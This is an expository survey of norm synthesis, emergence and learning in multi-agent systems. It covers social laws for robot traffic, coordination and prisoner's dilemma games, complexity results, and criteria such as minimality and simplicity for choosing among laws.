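# Norm Synthesis, Norm Emergence and Norm Learning in Agent Societies

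## Norms in a society of software agents and three ways to get them

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several autonomous programs, or agents, act in a shared environment and pursue their own goals. Two driverless cars meeting at a junction are a simple example. Car A comes from the west, car B comes from the south, and the middle of the junction has room for only one car. The cars will collide if both drive on and get stuck if both wait. Under a norm such as "give way to the car on your right", A lets B go first, and the cars don't need to exchange any messages. Three lines of research study how agents can get such norms. In norm synthesis, the norms are computed. In norm emergence, they arise from the agents' interactions. In norm learning, a new agent works out which norms are already in force.

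A programmer who writes the software for both cars has little need for a theory of norms, because they can give both cars the same rule. Different programmers may choose rules that conflict. Suppose A's programmer has chosen to give way to the right and B's programmer to give way to the left. If B is on A's right and A is on B's left, both cars stop and stay stopped. If the two programs are swapped, both cars drive on and collide. Either rule would have worked if both cars had followed it. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes the purpose of such rules as the "successful coexistence of multiple programs and programmers".

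The problem is hardest in open systems, which agents built by different parties can join and leave at any time. Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, gives electronic commerce, search and rescue, and supply chains as examples. Morales notes that nobody can predict how the agents in such systems will behave, and that some may be buggy or malicious.

### A rule, or what most agents do

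"Norm" has two meanings in this research. One is an explicit rule about what agents may, must or must not do in a given situation. Morales writes such a rule as a pair ⟨φ, θ(ac)⟩, where φ is a condition on what the agent perceives, ac is an action, and θ marks the action as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. For car A, the give-way rule prohibits going forward if the cells to the left and straight ahead are empty and the cell to the right holds a car heading left. The normative system is the set of all such rules in force.

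"Norm" can also mean a behaviour that most agents share. If nearly every car keeps to the right, emergence researchers say that a norm has emerged, even though no car stores a rule about it. The required share varies from study to study. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) surveys the literature and finds it divided between the two meanings. Work on synthesis, on artificial institutions and on agents that reason about their obligations treats norms as explicit rules, while work on emergence mostly treats them as shared behaviour that the agents do not represent as a norm.

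The survey questions whether a norm has really emerged in that second body of work, where agents may only have learned which action brings the highest reward before an observer declares that a norm exists. A related worry is that agents programmed with the same fixed action pass any threshold, even though nothing emerged. For avoiding collisions the distinction is mostly verbal, since cars that all keep right are safe whatever they represent internally. It starts to matter when circumstances change, because only an agent with an explicit rule, rather than just a habit, can pass the rule on to a newcomer or recognise a violation. Conte and Castelfranchi, whose work Morris-Martin and colleagues discuss, tried to join the two meanings. In their account, agents come to believe that a behaviour is prescribed, conform because of that belief, and spread it by conforming.

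*A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) sorts norms by how formal they are. Breaking a convention such as the handshake carries no formal penalty, breaking a social norm such as giving up a seat to an elderly passenger brings disapproval, and breaking a law brings fines. The review's search found 304 articles, of which 39 passed the screening. Of these, 27 take a purely emergent approach and 12 a hybrid one, in which, for example, a central observer proposes norms and the agents decide whether to adopt them. These proportions are a poor guide to the field as a whole, because the screening excluded studies of norms that people or institutions lay down in advance and dropped 29 papers for having too few citations per year.

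Agents built on language models fit neither meaning well. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the machine-readable rules of older systems with the norms a language model gets from ordinary sentences in its instructions or from its training. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the emergence sense has a different problem, because its usual definition assumes that the experimenter designed the mechanism of learning or punishment, while researchers may not know what mechanism operates inside a language model.

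### Making violations impossible, or making them costly

A designer who has chosen a norm still needs a way to make the agents comply. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre distinguish two ways, regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes violation impossible. A controller at the junction could cut the motor of any car that tries to enter out of turn, or the manufacturer could build the rule into the car. Enforcement leaves the agent able to break the norm but adds a sanction, which is either a penalty for breaking it or a reward for keeping it.

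Regimentation offers certainty, and it may be enough where a designer controls every agent. Some researchers do not call the result a normative system, because they hold that an agent that cannot do otherwise is not following a norm. The more practical objection is that rules written in advance do not cover every case. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that designers can write constraints for every situation only in small, controlled environments. They compare two driverless taxis that break a 50 km/h limit. One speeds along an empty, dry road just to arrive sooner, and should pay the fine. The other is carrying a passenger in a medical emergency, so the authority should waive its fine, but a built-in speed limiter would slow this taxi as much as the first.

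Enforcement has its own weakness. A self-interested agent can weigh the sanction against what it gains by breaking the norm. Suppose the taxi gains g by speeding, is caught with probability p and is then fined F. If it maximises its expected payoff, it speeds whenever g > pF. A large fine with little monitoring may therefore deter no better than a small fine with a lot of monitoring. Neither deters the car in another of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, whose owner wants to show publicly that the fines are affordable.

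An agent may also break a norm because it cannot keep all of them. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives the example of a sister who told you weeks ago not to help her cook and now asks you to help with the vegetables. Two obligations can also conflict if nobody could fulfil both at once. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes deciding before the agent is deployed which norms to drop, so that it need not spend effort resolving conflicts while it works.

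Both papers use "conflict" for such a clash, as does much of the literature, but synthesis researchers also use it for a collision between cars. It is safer to keep "conflict" for an undesired outcome of interaction and to call a clash between rules a norm contradiction, because either can occur without the other. Cars can collide at a junction that has no norms, and if four cars arrive together from four directions, a single consistent rule to give way to the right makes them all stop. A car with another on its right and an ambulance behind it has contradictory duties to give way and to clear the road, whether or not there is a collision.

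### Two games

Much of the theory rests on two small games. A game in this sense lists the players, their available choices, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. In a coordination game the players want to match. Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each keeps to the left or to the right (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
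| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **A keeps right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A third is for each driver to pick a side by tossing a fair coin, since neither can do better against a coin-tosser, and both then average a payoff of 0. The payoffs in the table give no reason to prefer left to right. The drivers need a shared expectation, which a convention supplies. In the 1969 account that Morales summarises, the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a regularity to which everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. Because of that preference, a convention doesn't need to be enforced.

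The prisoner's dilemma is different. Take two agents that share a network link, each of which can restrain its traffic or flood the link:

| | B restrains | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 5 by flooding and 3 by restraint. If B floods, A gets 1 by flooding and 0 by restraint. Flooding is better for A either way, and by symmetry for B, so in the only equilibrium both agents flood and get 1, although both would get 3 if they showed restraint. A norm of restraint would help both agents, but each would still gain by breaking it. Suppose now that every agent that floods is fined s. Flooding against a restrained partner then gives 5 − s, which is less than 3 when s exceeds 2, and flooding against a flooding partner gives 1 − s, which is less than 0 when s exceeds 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes restraint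 the better choice whatever the other agent does. If the monitor catches only a fraction p of violations and fines each one F, the expected fine pF must exceed 2.

The sociologist James Coleman, whose classification Morales adopts, made a corresponding distinction between conventions, which benefit both the individual and the group, and "essential" norms, which require the individual to sacrifice something for the group. Carrying one's litter to the next bin is an essential norm. A method that can establish a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, may not work for essential norms.

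### Who produces the norm, when, and from what

The three lines of research differ in who produces the norm, when, and from what information. Synthesis has two rows because a norm computed before the system runs (off-line) uses different information from one computed while it runs (on-line).

| | Who produces the norm | When | From what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-line synthesis | A designer or a design program | Before the agents run | A model of the possible states and actions |
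| On-line synthesis | Usually a central regulator | While the agents run | Observed conflicts and their aftermath |
| Emergence | The agents, by adapting to each other | While the agents run | Each agent's own encounters and payoffs |
| Learning | Nobody anew: a newcomer infers an existing norm | After it joins | Other agents' behaviour and sanctions |

Off-line synthesis can protect a system from the start. It includes the design of "social laws", which the designer assumes every agent will obey. But the task can be very large. A junction with five road cells, each either empty or holding a car heading in one of four directions, has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible arrangements. With fifty such cells, there are about 9 × 10³⁴. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that designing a useful law is, in general, NP-complete.

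A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for all of them, but none is known. Some NP-complete problems have algorithms with running times between polynomial and exponential, so a problem can be NP-complete without needing exponential time. The term also describes only the worst case, so particular instances may be easy. Finding a single conditional norm that correctly classifies recorded behaviour is also NP-complete, according to the overview in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026).

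On-line synthesis does not need a complete model. In Morales's version, a regulator watches the traffic and writes a norm after it sees a collision, so each new kind of collision has to happen at least once. Most on-line methods rely on a similar central mechanism. In *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) knew of only one that spreads the work over several agents.

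Emergence needs no central authority, so it takes fewer resources, and it lets norms change with the population. Morales objects that agents must be able and willing to take part, and that in most studies they choose from options known beforehand, such as left or right. This objection seems fair for systems that outside agents can join, but weak where a single firm supplies all the agents.

In norm learning, in the narrower sense of norm identification, a newcomer learns an existing norm without changing it. The evidence is often ambiguous. Morris-Martin and colleagues note that an action may break a norm but go unpunished because nobody happened to enforce it. An agent that has identified a norm still has to decide whether to follow it.

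Authors classify these approaches differently. Morales treats emergence as a type of on-line synthesis in which the agents do the synthesising, while *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) divides the field into spontaneous emergence and the handling of explicit norms.

### What makes a set of norms good

Researchers judge normative systems by five main goals. Effectiveness, or conflict-freeness, is the degree to which the norms prevent conflicts when agents comply. Minimality, in the literature on social laws, means restricting agents no more than the designer's specification requires. Compactness means having few norms with few conditions, so that agents can reason with them cheaply. Liberality means leaving agents as much freedom of action as possible while still avoiding conflicts. Stability means that no agent gains by abandoning the norm while the others keep it.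 Tennenholtz (1998) noted that earlier work on social laws had neglected stability by assuming obedience, although an agent from a different designer might find a law irrational to obey. (Emergence researchers also use "stability" for a norm that lasts.)

The goals can conflict even at one junction. The rule "never enter" is compact and prevents every collision there, but no car gets across. A separate rule for each arrangement of cars could hold a car back only when it must wait, but every car would then have to search a long rulebook.

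"Minimality" is used in two senses. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) defines a minimal law as a useful law that places the fewest constraints on the agents, which is close to liberality. Elsewhere the word refers to a small number of norms, which is compactness. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) treats minimality and simplicity as separate criteria. The two senses are easy to confuse. For example, Morales's dissertation equates Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's minimality with liberality in the opening chapter and with compactness in the next.

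## Laws designed before the agents run

Around 1990, a Stanford project planned to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building, with members of the department programming them individually. Off-line synthesis grew out of situations like this. Shoham and Tennenholtz posed the problem of computing laws for such a society in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and worked it out in a longer paper in 1995.

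A social law is a compromise between having a single programmer write all the robots' programs and letting everyone program freely, with the robots sorting out each encounter as it happens. Shoham and Tennenholtz object to using a single programmer because no one person would control all the robots, each new arrival would mean reprogramming the others, and the programmer would still need some method for handling the interactions. If everyone programs freely, the robots must negotiate or appeal to a central controller. With many robots, the controller may be overloaded, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step. If every robot follows a law to keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages, and each programmer can still choose the route. Shoham and Tennenholtz accept that some negotiation may remain necessary, and want laws to make it rare.

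### Traffic laws for a grid of robots

Their test case is an n × n grid with m robots. At each step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and two robots collide if they occupy the same cell. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, except that the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c > 1. Standing still takes time but uses no energy. The robots receive destinations at random times, and their only task is to reach them.

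Traffic Law 1, for robots without sensors, requires every robot to keep moving along one fixed cycle that passes through every cell. The cycle snakes down the grid, going left along even rows and right along odd ones (counted from the bottom), and climbs back to the top in the rightmost column. The robots all advance one cell at a time, so the gaps between them never change and they can't collide. Because the law fixes the whole route, the programmer has nothing to plan. However, a trip can take on the order of n² steps on an n × n grid. A robot whose destination is the cell just behind it has to go round nearly the whole cycle, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100 × 100 grid.

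Doing better takes sensors. Traffic Law 2 assumes that a robot can detect others in the cells around it, including the diagonal ones, and that m is at most on the order of √n. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered giving each robot a number and letting the robots move in turn, but travel times would then grow in proportion to m. Simply giving way to the right soon produces deadlocks. They instead lay a coarse grid of one-way lanes over the fine one, enclosing squares 2m cells wide, with these rules:

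- Odd rows of the coarse grid run right and even rows left. Odd columns run down and even columns up.
- At a junction of two lanes, the robot that first came within one cell of it goes first. In a tie, the robot travelling along a column does.
- A robot may turn from a row into a column, or the reverse, only k times before it leaves the lanes for the square that contains its destination. Here k is a small constant.
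- Inside the square, the robot drives along the lowest internal row until it reaches the end or finds another robot in front of it. It then waits for 2n + ckm time units.
- After finishing the row, it must get to a fixed cell g, which is 4m − 2 cells away, in exactly 4m − 2 steps, visiting its destination as it goes. It leaves by a fixed path and rejoins the lanes as if at a junction.
- Otherwise, a robot may stop only if the one in front of it is standing still.

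The rule about g prevents collisions inside a square. A robot that has to cover 4m − 2 cells in 4m − 2 steps cannot pause or make a detour, so of two robots on their way to g, the one that entered the square earlier is always closer. The long wait gives the other robots time to reach their own goals, and the waiting robot can switch its engine off.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no collisions occur under this law. They also prove that if a robot alone on the grid could reach its destination in t time units, it has a plan that takes t + 2n + o(n) under the law, where o(n) stands for terms that become negligible compared with n as the grid grows. A trip of length n therefore takes about three times as long as it would for a robot alone on the grid. On a grid 10,000 cells wide with 100 robots, a trip can take 100 million steps under Law 1, while Law 2 adds roughly 20,000 time units, plus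 the smaller terms. The extra energy is negligible on long trips. Short trips are still slow for their length, because the robot waits more than 2n time units even when its destination is close.

Other versions of the law make different trade-offs. Traffic Law 3 drops the long wait, which pays off if restarting is cheap. Traffic Law 5 applies the pattern of a single square to the whole grid, and needs neither sensors nor stops. But a robot with several destinations may miss some of them on one pass and have to come round again. (Traffic Law 4 adds lanes for different speeds.)

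| | Number of robots | Sensing | Time to reach a destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Law 1 | Fewer than n | None | On the order of n² |
| Traffic Law 2 | On the order of √n | Adjacent cells | t + 2n + o(n) |
| Traffic Law 3 | On the order of √n | Adjacent cells | About ct |
| Traffic Law 5 | Fewer than n | None | 4n |

### Useful laws in general

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out these laws by hand. They define a general model to ask whether a computer could find such laws. In this model, all agents have the same set of states and the same set of actions. A constraint is a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in every state where condition φ holds. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.

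The effect of an action depends on what the other agents do, so the model gives a set of possible outcomes. T(s, a, L) is the set of states an agent may end up in after doing a in state s while law L is in force. For example, a car that turns left may end up in the side street or in a crash. If the law makes oncoming cars wait, the side street is the only possible outcome. A stricter law can therefore remove possible outcomes but never add any. If the law forbids a in s, the set is empty.

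The designer also chooses some "focal" states that agents may need to move between. A legal plan assigns to every state an action that the law permits there. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, some legal plan is certain to get an agent from s₁ to s₂, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law can fail by being so lax that other agents can block every plan, or so strict that it permits no plan that reaches s₂.

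The proof that finding a useful law is NP-complete relies on 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn the list into a chain of states with one step per clause. In state i, the agent has one action for each of the three terms in clause i. Each action leads to state i + 1 only if the law forbids the action for the opposite term. An extra action leads back to the start from any state, and the focal states are the two ends of the chain.

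For example, the clauses "x or y or not-z" and "not-x or not-y or not-z" are both satisfied when x is true and z is false. The matching law forbids the actions "not-x" and "z", so "x" moves the agent out of state 1 and "not-z" moves it out of state 2. Conversely, any useful law must leave at least one working action in each state. A working action is permitted and its opposite is forbidden, so the terms for all the working actions can be made true without contradiction, and this satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding useful laws would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

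Some restrictions make the problem polynomial. Let n now be the number of states of an agent, and suppose that at most about log n transitions can change any given state. A polynomial algorithm then exists if three more conditions hold: the number of focal states is bounded by a constant, there is a plan between any two of them that always passes through the same sequence of states, and this plan has at most about log n / log log n steps. Dropping any one of these three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. The bound on the number of steps comes from counting paths. With log n choices at each step, there are (log n)^(log n / log log n) = n paths of that length, few enough for a program to list them all.

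Synthesis also takes polynomial time for "modular" agents. If such an agent has n possible states, each state consists of about log n components, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, and only a constant number of constraints affect how each component changes. But the running time is polynomial in n, which grows exponentially with the number of components. Thirty components with two values each give more than a billion states.

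### Richer objectives, costs and changing norms

Getting from one focal state to another is a limited objective. A designer may also want to ensure that two cars are never in the middle of a junction together and that every waiting car eventually crosses. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) let the designer write objectives in Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), which describes what groups of agents can bring about over time. For example, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ means that the agents in group A can ensure that φ always holds, whatever the other agents do.

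A law in this setting removes some of the agents' actions in some states, and a program called a model checker tests whether the objective holds in the resulting system. If the objective is an ATL formula, the test takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. Synthesis therefore stays within NP, since a computer can check a proposed law quickly. A law can also use ATL formulas as conditions for actions, as in "a car may enter only if it can make sure of getting out again". Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, prove that synthesis is still NP-complete when any ATL formula can be a condition.

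Bans can be expensive to impose, and some objectives matter more than others. In 2010 Ågotnes and Wooldridge therefore recast synthesis as an optimisation problem, which Ågotnes (2012) presents in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*. The designer assigns a value to each objective, adds up the values of those a law achieves, and subtracts the law's cost. Suppose that preventing collisions is worth 100, getting every car across is worth 20, and each ban costs 3. A law that achieves both objectives with four bans scores 108, while a law that uses two bans and only prevents collisions scores 94.

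The designer may not know these costs, and agents who are compensated for each ban have a reason to exaggerate them. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) addresses this with an auction. Each agent reports its cost x per banned action, and the designer knows only the probability distribution of that cost, with density f and cumulative distribution F. For each of the agent's bans, the mechanism subtracts x + F(x)/f(x), which is more than the reported cost, from the law's value. It then chooses the law with the highest remaining value.

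An example with one agent and one possible ban shows why this works. The ban is worth 10 to the designer, and the agent's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Under the formula, the ban counts as costing twice what the agent reports, so the designer buys it for 5 whenever the agent reports 5 or less. An agent with a cost of 3 earns 2 by telling the truth and can't earn more by lying. An agent with a cost of 7 stays free, even though the ban is worth more to the designer than it would cost the agent. The mechanism forgoes some worthwhile bans to keep payments down, which maximises the designer's expected profit. With many agents and actions, choosing the law is NP-hard, so Wu and colleagues translate it into integer linear programming, for which mature solvers exist.

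In all these versions the law is static, meaning that it forbids the same actions every time a given state recurs. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple case in which every static law fails. A producer makes one item at a time, and two consumers keep asking for items. When both are waiting, the law can forbid serving the first, the second, or neither. Under either ban one consumer is never served, and without a ban the producer may serve the same one forever.

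They give the normative system its own state, which changes as events unfold and determines what the law forbids at each point. A counter that gives each consumer priority in turn is enough here, and so is a queue. Traffic Law 2 already needs this kind of memory, because a snapshot of a junction doesn't show which robot arrived first. The added power makes synthesis EXPTIME-complete, which means it has no polynomial-time algorithm. This has not been proven for NP-complete problems.

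### Finding a law by looking for failures

Another line of work uses planning languages, which describe a state as a set of facts and an action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) treats a law as an edit to such a description. The law can remove actions, change what they require, or make an agent wait until some fact holds, such as a light being green.

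Karpas and colleagues set a stricter standard than usefulness, which requires only that each agent have some plan that works. They call a law robust for rational agents if, whenever each agent picks a plan that would work for it alone, all the plans succeed together in any order of execution. Under a robust law, each agent can plan without considering the others.

Checking every combination would take too long, so they use an ordinary planning program to look for a failure. The program keeps a private copy of the facts for each agent and one shared copy. It searches for plans that all succeed on the private copies but, when executed in some order on the shared copy, lead to a failed action or a deadlock. If there are none, the law is robust. The original test assumes that agents never revise their plans. Tuisov and Karpas (2020) drop this assumption in *Automated verification of social law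 robustness for reactive agents*, and *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings* extends the test to numeric variables.

A checker that returns the failure it has found can also help to design the law. The search in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) starts with no bans and adds one at a time, testing each resulting law. With |A| actions there are 2^|A| possible laws, but every robust law must ban at least one action from each failure found, or the same failure could happen again. If there are 800 actions and the failing plan uses 30 of them, the search has 30 bans to try next instead of 800. It also abandons any law that leaves an agent unable to reach its goal, since further bans cannot help. The search will find a robust law if banning actions can produce one, but it cannot produce solutions that require more than bans, such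 as a traffic light.

*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) shows that law design closely resembles the hitting-set problem, a classic problem in graph theory. In its example, three factories must each dump waste in a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Banning factory A from dumping on day 1, B on day 2 and C on day 3 prevents this. Each ban removes one action from one fatal combination, so the task is to choose a set of actions to ban, called a hitting set, that includes at least one from every such combination. Finding the smallest law that does this is NP-hard even when the agents act only once, but known approximation algorithms for hitting sets can be used.

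Shi and Naumov use "useful" for any law that rules out the prohibited outcomes, so a ban on every action would qualify. To avoid this, a designer can start from a law that leaves each agent a safe default action, and then remove bans. (Which of several useful laws restricts agents least, or is simplest, is the question that Fitoussi and Tennenholtz took up.)

Most of this work assumes that actions have deterministic effects. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) allows for chance and replaces goals with rewards. Let E be the reward an agent can expect if it plans assuming that all the others follow a default policy, such as standing still. A system is α-robust if every agent still gets at least αE when all of them carry out such plans.

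In the smallest example, two robots in opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid swap places. Each has two shortest routes, and they collide if both go through the same empty corner. A law that permits only clockwise movement prevents the collision and gives α = 1. To compute α in general, Fernandez and colleagues first find every optimal action for each agent planning alone. They then work out, for each agent, which combination of these actions would leave it worst off.

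Their experiments on longer grids include a speed limit. Fast moves sometimes went astray, while slow ones never did but cost twice as much. Requiring slow moves along with the clockwise law gave α = 1, but it left the robots better off only on short grids, because on longer ones the added cost outweighed the benefit of certainty. The method checks laws that a person proposes but does not yet generate them.

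### Incomplete knowledge and disobedience

Off-line design depends on knowing the system in advance. Traffic Law 2, for instance, uses m to set both the size of the squares and the length of the waits. Robots can come and go without anyone reprogramming the rest, but only up to the number the designer allowed for. Planning languages reduce the designer's work, since they require descriptions of actions and facts rather than a list of every state. They do not help with actions the designer did not foresee, and Fernandez and colleagues also need to know the probability of every outcome. The need for advance knowledge is therefore a small problem in a warehouse, where one firm knows the floor plan and the robots, and a much larger one in an open system.

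The other objection is that agents may not obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked how vulnerable a society would be to "rogue agents". Under Traffic Law 1 it would be very vulnerable, because the robots have no sensors. If one stops, even because of an empty battery, the robot behind runs into it. Karpas and colleagues test whether an agent can reach its goal when all the others are trying to stop it, but the hostile agents can use only the actions the law allows, so the test doesn't cover disobedience. The payments in Wu and colleagues' auction give agents a reason to accept a law, but the model then deletes the banned actions, so it leaves out an agent that takes the money and breaks the law anyway.

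Shi and Naumov propose a partial remedy: make sure someone is responsible for every failure. Suppose the law's only ban is on factory A dumping on day 1. If all three factories dump on day 1, A has broken the law. If they all dump on day 2 or day 3, B and C are responsible, because either could have dumped safely on day 1. One ban is therefore enough to ensure that someone is responsible for every failure, although saving the fish by law alone takes three bans.

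## Choosing the least restrictive and the simplest law

In Shi and Naumov's river, three bans are enough to save the fish. A law with six bans, which gives each factory one day of its own and bans it from dumping on the other two, also saves them, but each factory loses a day that it could safely have used. Both laws are useful, so we cannot choose between them by usefulness. When Fitoussi and Tennenholtz took up the problem in 1998, researchers knew that different laws could meet the same specification, but nobody had proposed a criterion for choosing among them. Their first criterion, minimality, favours laws that restrict the agents least. In 2000 they added simplicity, which favours laws that agents with poor sensors can still obey.

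### Useful laws and minimal laws

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz define an environment for two agents as ⟨N, S₁, S₂⟩, where N = {1, 2} is the set of agents and Sᵢ is the set of strategies available to agent i. They represent a goal as the set of strategy pairs (s₁, s₂) that achieve it. A liveness goal, such as reaching a particular street, belongs to one agent, and that agent should be able to achieve it. A safety goal, such as avoiding collisions, must hold whatever the agents choose to do.

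A social law forbids a set of strategies F₁ ⊆ S₁ to agent 1 and a set F₂ ⊆ S₂ to agent 2. It is useful if it meets two conditions:

- For each of its liveness goals, an agent has a permitted strategy that achieves the goal against every permitted strategy of the other agent.
- Every pair of permitted strategies achieves every safety goal.

A useful law (F₁, F₂) is minimal if there is no other useful law (F₁′, F₂′) with F₁′ ⊆ F₁ and F₂′ ⊆ F₂. This means the designer can't lift one or more of its bans and still have a useful law.

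Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Safety requires them to keep to the same side, so the safety goal is {(left, left), (right, right)}. Each car must also be allowed at least one option, or it could not get past. Forbidding left to car A alone fails, because B may still keep left while A keeps right. Only two laws are useful, one forbidding left to both cars and the other forbidding right to both. Neither forbids a subset of what the other forbids, so both are minimal and the criterion cannot rank them. Counting bans doesn't rank them either, since each law has two. Minimal laws therefore need not be unique, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz accept that choosing between them may require a criterion from outside the model.

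### Robots on a ring

Their main example is an assembly line with n stations in a circle. At each step, a robot moves one station clockwise, moves one back, or waits. Two robots collide if they end up at the same station. Each robot can see whether the two stations ahead of it and the two behind it are occupied, and any station may be its destination.

The law "always move clockwise" prevents collisions for the same reason as Traffic Law 1 on the grid, and a robot reaches any station in at most n − 1 steps. But the law leaves the robots no choice at all. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz derive a less restrictive law, under which a robot's options depend on the two stations behind it:

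| Stations behind the robot | Clockwise law | Less restrictive law |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest one occupied | Forward | Forward |
| Nearest one free, next one occupied | Forward | Forward or wait |
| Both free | Forward | Forward, wait or back |

A robot with another directly behind it has to move on, so it can neither block its follower nor be hit by it. A robot may back up only if both stations are free, because a robot two stations behind could otherwise move forward into the same gap. Moving clockwise is always legal, so every station remains within reach. The law is also minimal, since lifting any of its bans while keeping the existing permissions would make a collision possible. (So is its mirror image, in which moving anticlockwise is always legal.)

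The less restrictive law relies on sensors, which the clockwise law does not need, so a robot with a faulty rear sensor may wait when it should move and cause a collision. It also does not shorten the worst trip, because a robot with others close behind it may still have to go all the way round. But when there is room, it lets a robot pause at a station or go back to one it has just passed. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz value this flexibility mainly because an agent's goals or abilities may change after the law is in force.

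The same idea applies to a consensus problem from distributed computing. Several processes each hold a 0 or a 1, communicate by broadcasting single bits, and must all hold the same value by time T. If the first processes to broadcast all started with the same value, they must all end with that value, as must the other processes. A strict law appoints one process as "general". It broadcasts a value in the first round, and the others copy it and never change it. Under the less restrictive law, any process may broadcast first, provided that it sends its own initial value. At time T, every process adopts the majority of the values sent in the first round in which any process broadcast, or 0 if there is a tie. The general has to broadcast only if no other process has done so by T − 1, and the processes may change their values freely until the deadline. This law is minimal, but other decision rules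 would work as well as the majority rule.

Relaxing a law can cause problems for agents that relied on it. Suppose a lorry can park in a bay or in front of a warehouse's front door, and a forklift can leave by the front or back door. They obstruct each other only if both use the front door. A law that confines the lorry to the bay is not minimal, because even without it each vehicle has a strategy that always works (the bay for the lorry, the back door for the forklift). But without the law, a forklift programmed to use the front door may get stuck. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore call a law "minimally preserving" if a designer can't relax it further without spoiling a strategy that already works, as is the case with the law about the bay.

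### Comparing laws by number, importance and reward

A minimal law can contain far more bans than necessary. For example, suppose a bridge can carry three cars together but collapses if a lorry crosses with any of them. A law can prevent a collapse at noon with one ban, on the lorry crossing then, or with three, one for each car. Both laws are minimal, because lifting any one ban would allow a collapse. Shi and Naumov call a law with the fewest possible bans "minimum" to distinguish it from a minimal one. Wu and colleagues' auction extends this count to agents with different costs by putting a price on each ban.

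One problem with counting bans is that the total depends on how finely the designer describes the actions. If "cross" is split into "cross slowly" and "cross fast", one ban becomes two. Counting also gives equal weight to bans that matter and bans that don't. *Conservative Social Laws* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2012) gives the example of an administrator who can lend a laptop to a director or to any of three teachers, who can pass it among themselves. Banning a loan to the first teacher adds one to the count, even though the ban changes nothing important if nobody cares which teacher has the laptop.

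Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also let the designer list features of the existing system that are worth keeping, in order of importance. Suppose the director must never have a choice between keeping the laptop and returning it. A law can ensure this with a single ban, on either action. But if the law bans returning the laptop, the administrator may never get it back, so a designer who ranks its return as the most important feature should ban keeping it instead. Such a list could also break the tie between the two cars, for example if one of them can detect only the right-hand kerb. The drawback is that laws are compared only by the most important feature each one destroys, so a law that destroys every feature except the top one is ranked above a law that destroys only the top one.

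When chance affects the outcome, the designer can compare laws by the reward that agents can count on. In Fernandez and colleagues' framework this is αE, where α is the robustness of the law and E is the reward an agent expects when it plans as if the others stood still. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour might be fully robust (α = 1) but offer a low expected reward (E = 50), so an agent can count on 50. A looser limit with α = 0.8 and E = 90 gives 72, so it is better even though it is less robust. If its robustness fell to α = 0.5, the looser limit would give only 45. These figures assume that everyone obeys the law and plans optimally on the same basis. Agents with different rewards may also prefer different laws, and Fernandez and colleagues leave it to the designer to balance their interests.

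### How hard it is to relax a law

One way to compute a minimal law is to start with a useful law and lift bans while it remains useful. This is easy in Shi and Naumov's setting, where agents act once and the law only has to rule out bad outcomes. For each ban, a program checks whether some fatal combination contains that banned action and no other. If every ban passes, the law is minimal.

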